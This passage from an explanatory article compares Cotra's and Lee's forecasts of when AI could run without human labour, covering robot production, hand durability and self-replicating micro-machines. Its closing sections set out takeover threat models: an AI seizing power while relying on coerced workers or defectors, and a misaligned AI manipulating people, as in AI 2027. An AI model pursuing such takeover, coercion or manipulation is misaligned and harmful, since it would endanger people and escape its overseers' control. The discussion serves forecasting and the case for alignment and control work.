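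Cotra's forecast allows ten years for robot bodies to become good enough and for the robots to be made and installed. If about 7 million robots could do the physical work that sustains today's AI, making them would take three to four years after demand surged, at the output Denain and Rivière consider plausible. Allowing up to two more years for installation leaves four or five years for the bodies to become good enough. The next table combines each person's view of bodies with the other's view of production.

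| | Good bodies in about 5 years | Good bodies in 30–40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Production and installation take about 5 years | 10 years (Cotra) | 35–45 years |
| Production and installation take 10–20 years | 15–25 years | About 50 years (Lee) |

If Lee accepted Cotra's date for good robot bodies but kept his own estimate for production, his forecast would be 25 to 35 years earlier. If he instead accepted only her view of production, it would be just 5 to 15 years earlier.

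If robot output keeps doubling, it soon makes up for even a large difference in the number of robots. If factories were making 7.5 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030 (the middle of Denain and Rivière's plausible range) and output then doubled every year, the world would have made 100 million in total by the spring of 2034 and a billion by the middle of 2037. These dates assume that demand surges at the end of 2027 and that the supply of parts keeps up. Money may not be the obstacle, since 31 forecasters on Metaculus gave an 80% chance that some state or organization would launch a $500 billion project to expand robot manufacturing before 2031.

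### How long good bodies might take

Forethought guesses that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, more slowly than AI software. For example, if a good robot hand lasts 45 days in a warehouse, making it last as long as a robot that lasts three years would take a 24-fold improvement, or about 4.6 doublings. At Forethought's pace, that would take between 5 and 18 years. Adding five years for production and installation gives 10 to 23 years, which is much closer to Cotra's forecast than to Lee's.

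This is a stretch, because Forethought's figure is not about how long hands last, and durability may improve more slowly than other things. The hand also has to become more dexterous, which tends to make it more fragile. But AI might not need a hand that lasts three years, since it could make do with cruder hands or keep replacing worn ones.

Lee's longer timeline is most plausible if the human body has advantages that ordinary engineering can't match. He points out that airplanes are in some ways more sophisticated than birds, but nobody is close to building a machine that can land on a branch and is as energy-efficient as a bird. A robot that works for hours and heals its own cuts might also need a kind of technology that doesn't exist yet. But AI may not need such a robot to run a mine or a chip factory.

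Cotra wants to know why robots don't already have good hands. Perhaps nobody knows how to make them, or perhaps a company could do it for $100 million but wouldn't earn the money back. If the obstacle is money, better control software would also lead to better hardware, because companies would have a reason to pay for the hands. If the obstacle is a lack of knowledge, progress depends on how quickly very capable AI can solve engineering problems that need physical testing. Lee should therefore change his forecast in response to the November news about AI research only if he thinks smarter AI would also produce better robots.

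### If humanoids stall

Suppose that by 2036 specialized machines do most of the work in the AI supply chain but hardly anyone buys humanoids. Lee would take this as a sign that people were still essential. Cotra would move her forecast later if no kind of machine was taking over more of the chain.

In the first case, whether she should also lengthen it depends on why the humanoids had stalled. If they lost out to cheaper two-armed robots on wheels that did the same jobs, self-sufficiency could still arrive at about the same time, with a few climbing machines for ladders and telephone poles. If they failed because their hands and joints kept breaking, general-purpose robots on wheels would have much the same trouble, since they use similar hands and joints.

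If general-purpose robots of every shape were held back, specialized machines could still cut the number of people AI needs by 99% without getting it to zero. Cotra's forecast would then be wrong despite the large fall in the number she wants to track. Counting wheeled robots that do varied work, as well as humanoids, would help tell these cases apart. Cotra would also like to see a graph of how quickly robot hands are improving. She says that if general-purpose robot control stagnated over the next couple of years, she would expect self-sufficiency through robots to take longer.

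### Machines too small to be humanoids

AI might also become self-sufficient without large numbers of robots. In the debate, Cotra imagined superintelligent AI in a data center directing people and robots through biology experiments, which might produce tiny, partly biological machines that could copy themselves. In January, Cotra had mentioned bacteria-like machines that could replicate within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

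If that worked, production would take very little time. Starting from one machine weighing a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, a population that doubled every three hours would reach a million tons after 80 doublings, or ten days. It would run out of food or energy long before then, but even a far slower version would multiply much faster than robots do. Because the machines would use common raw materials, AI would also no longer need many of the scattered mines and suppliers that Lee thinks would tie it to people.

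Nearly all the delay would be in inventing the microscopic self-copying machines. Besides copying themselves, they would have to run AI, or build and power something that could. Until they did, the AI would still depend on ordinary chips and power plants, and on whoever ran the laboratory. Microscopic machines that copy themselves are clearly possible, since bacteria do it, but designing one that could replace a data center is a very different problem.

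Cotra finds it hard to justify giving this a very low probability. AI far more intelligent than the best human scientists might discover radically new technology quickly, and there is no track record to show how quickly. Lee thinks enough smart AI would probably find a way eventually, but that it could plausibly take decades. His forecast covers every route to self-sufficiency, so he must give this one less than a 10% chance within twenty years.

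Even a small chance would matter for a forecast close to 50%. If robots had a 45% chance of making AI self-sufficient by 2036, and microscopic machines had an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.55 × 0.9 = 50.5%

### Takeover before self-sufficiency

AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also end itself. According to a 2025 report on extinction risk by the research organization RAND, AI would need to be able to survive without human maintainers to cause human extinction. Cotra's test is stricter because it also requires deployment.

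Dependence on human labor gives AI a reason to keep people alive only if it wants to survive and understands what it depends on. An AI that didn't care about its own future, or wrongly believed that its robots could do the work without people, might still try to kill everyone. The dependence also protects humanity from extinction better than it protects most individuals. If AI needed 30 million workers, they would be about 0.4% of the world's population. Adding nine people to feed and supply each worker would bring the total to only about 4%.

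As Cotra grants, AI could take power and keep it while still relying on people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. That would be in 2027, years before even 2031, when Cotra thought self-sufficiency was only possible. An AI that took power in 2027 would have to rule for years through people who could, in principle, stop working.

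Those people's bargaining power would depend on how many of them AI needed. If it needed 30 million, or about one person in 270 worldwide, it would have to pay, persuade or threaten people on the scale of a government, including many with particular skills in particular places. If it needed 3,000, or one person in 2.7 million, the small group of coerced people or willing defectors that worries Cotra could be enough. AI that could talk untrained workers through each job would have more people to choose from.

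Specialized machines could therefore increase the risk of a takeover without making AI self-sufficient. They might cut the number of workers AI needs from millions to thousands while humanoids were still rare and unreliable. Lee's evidence that the last 1% of the work will be hard to automate is somewhat reassuring about extinction, but much less so about takeover. Cotra expects milestones short of self-sufficiency, such as how many workers AI needs and how much expertise they must have, to be more directly relevant to policy.

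AI could also use people to build what it needs to survive without them. In *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with its makers' goals) manipulates people into doing this. Cotra therefore argues that companies shouldn't wait for self-sufficient AI before they work on alignment and control. She suggests watching for signs that an AI is trying to depend less on people, since an AI that attempted a takeover today would probably have to do that first.
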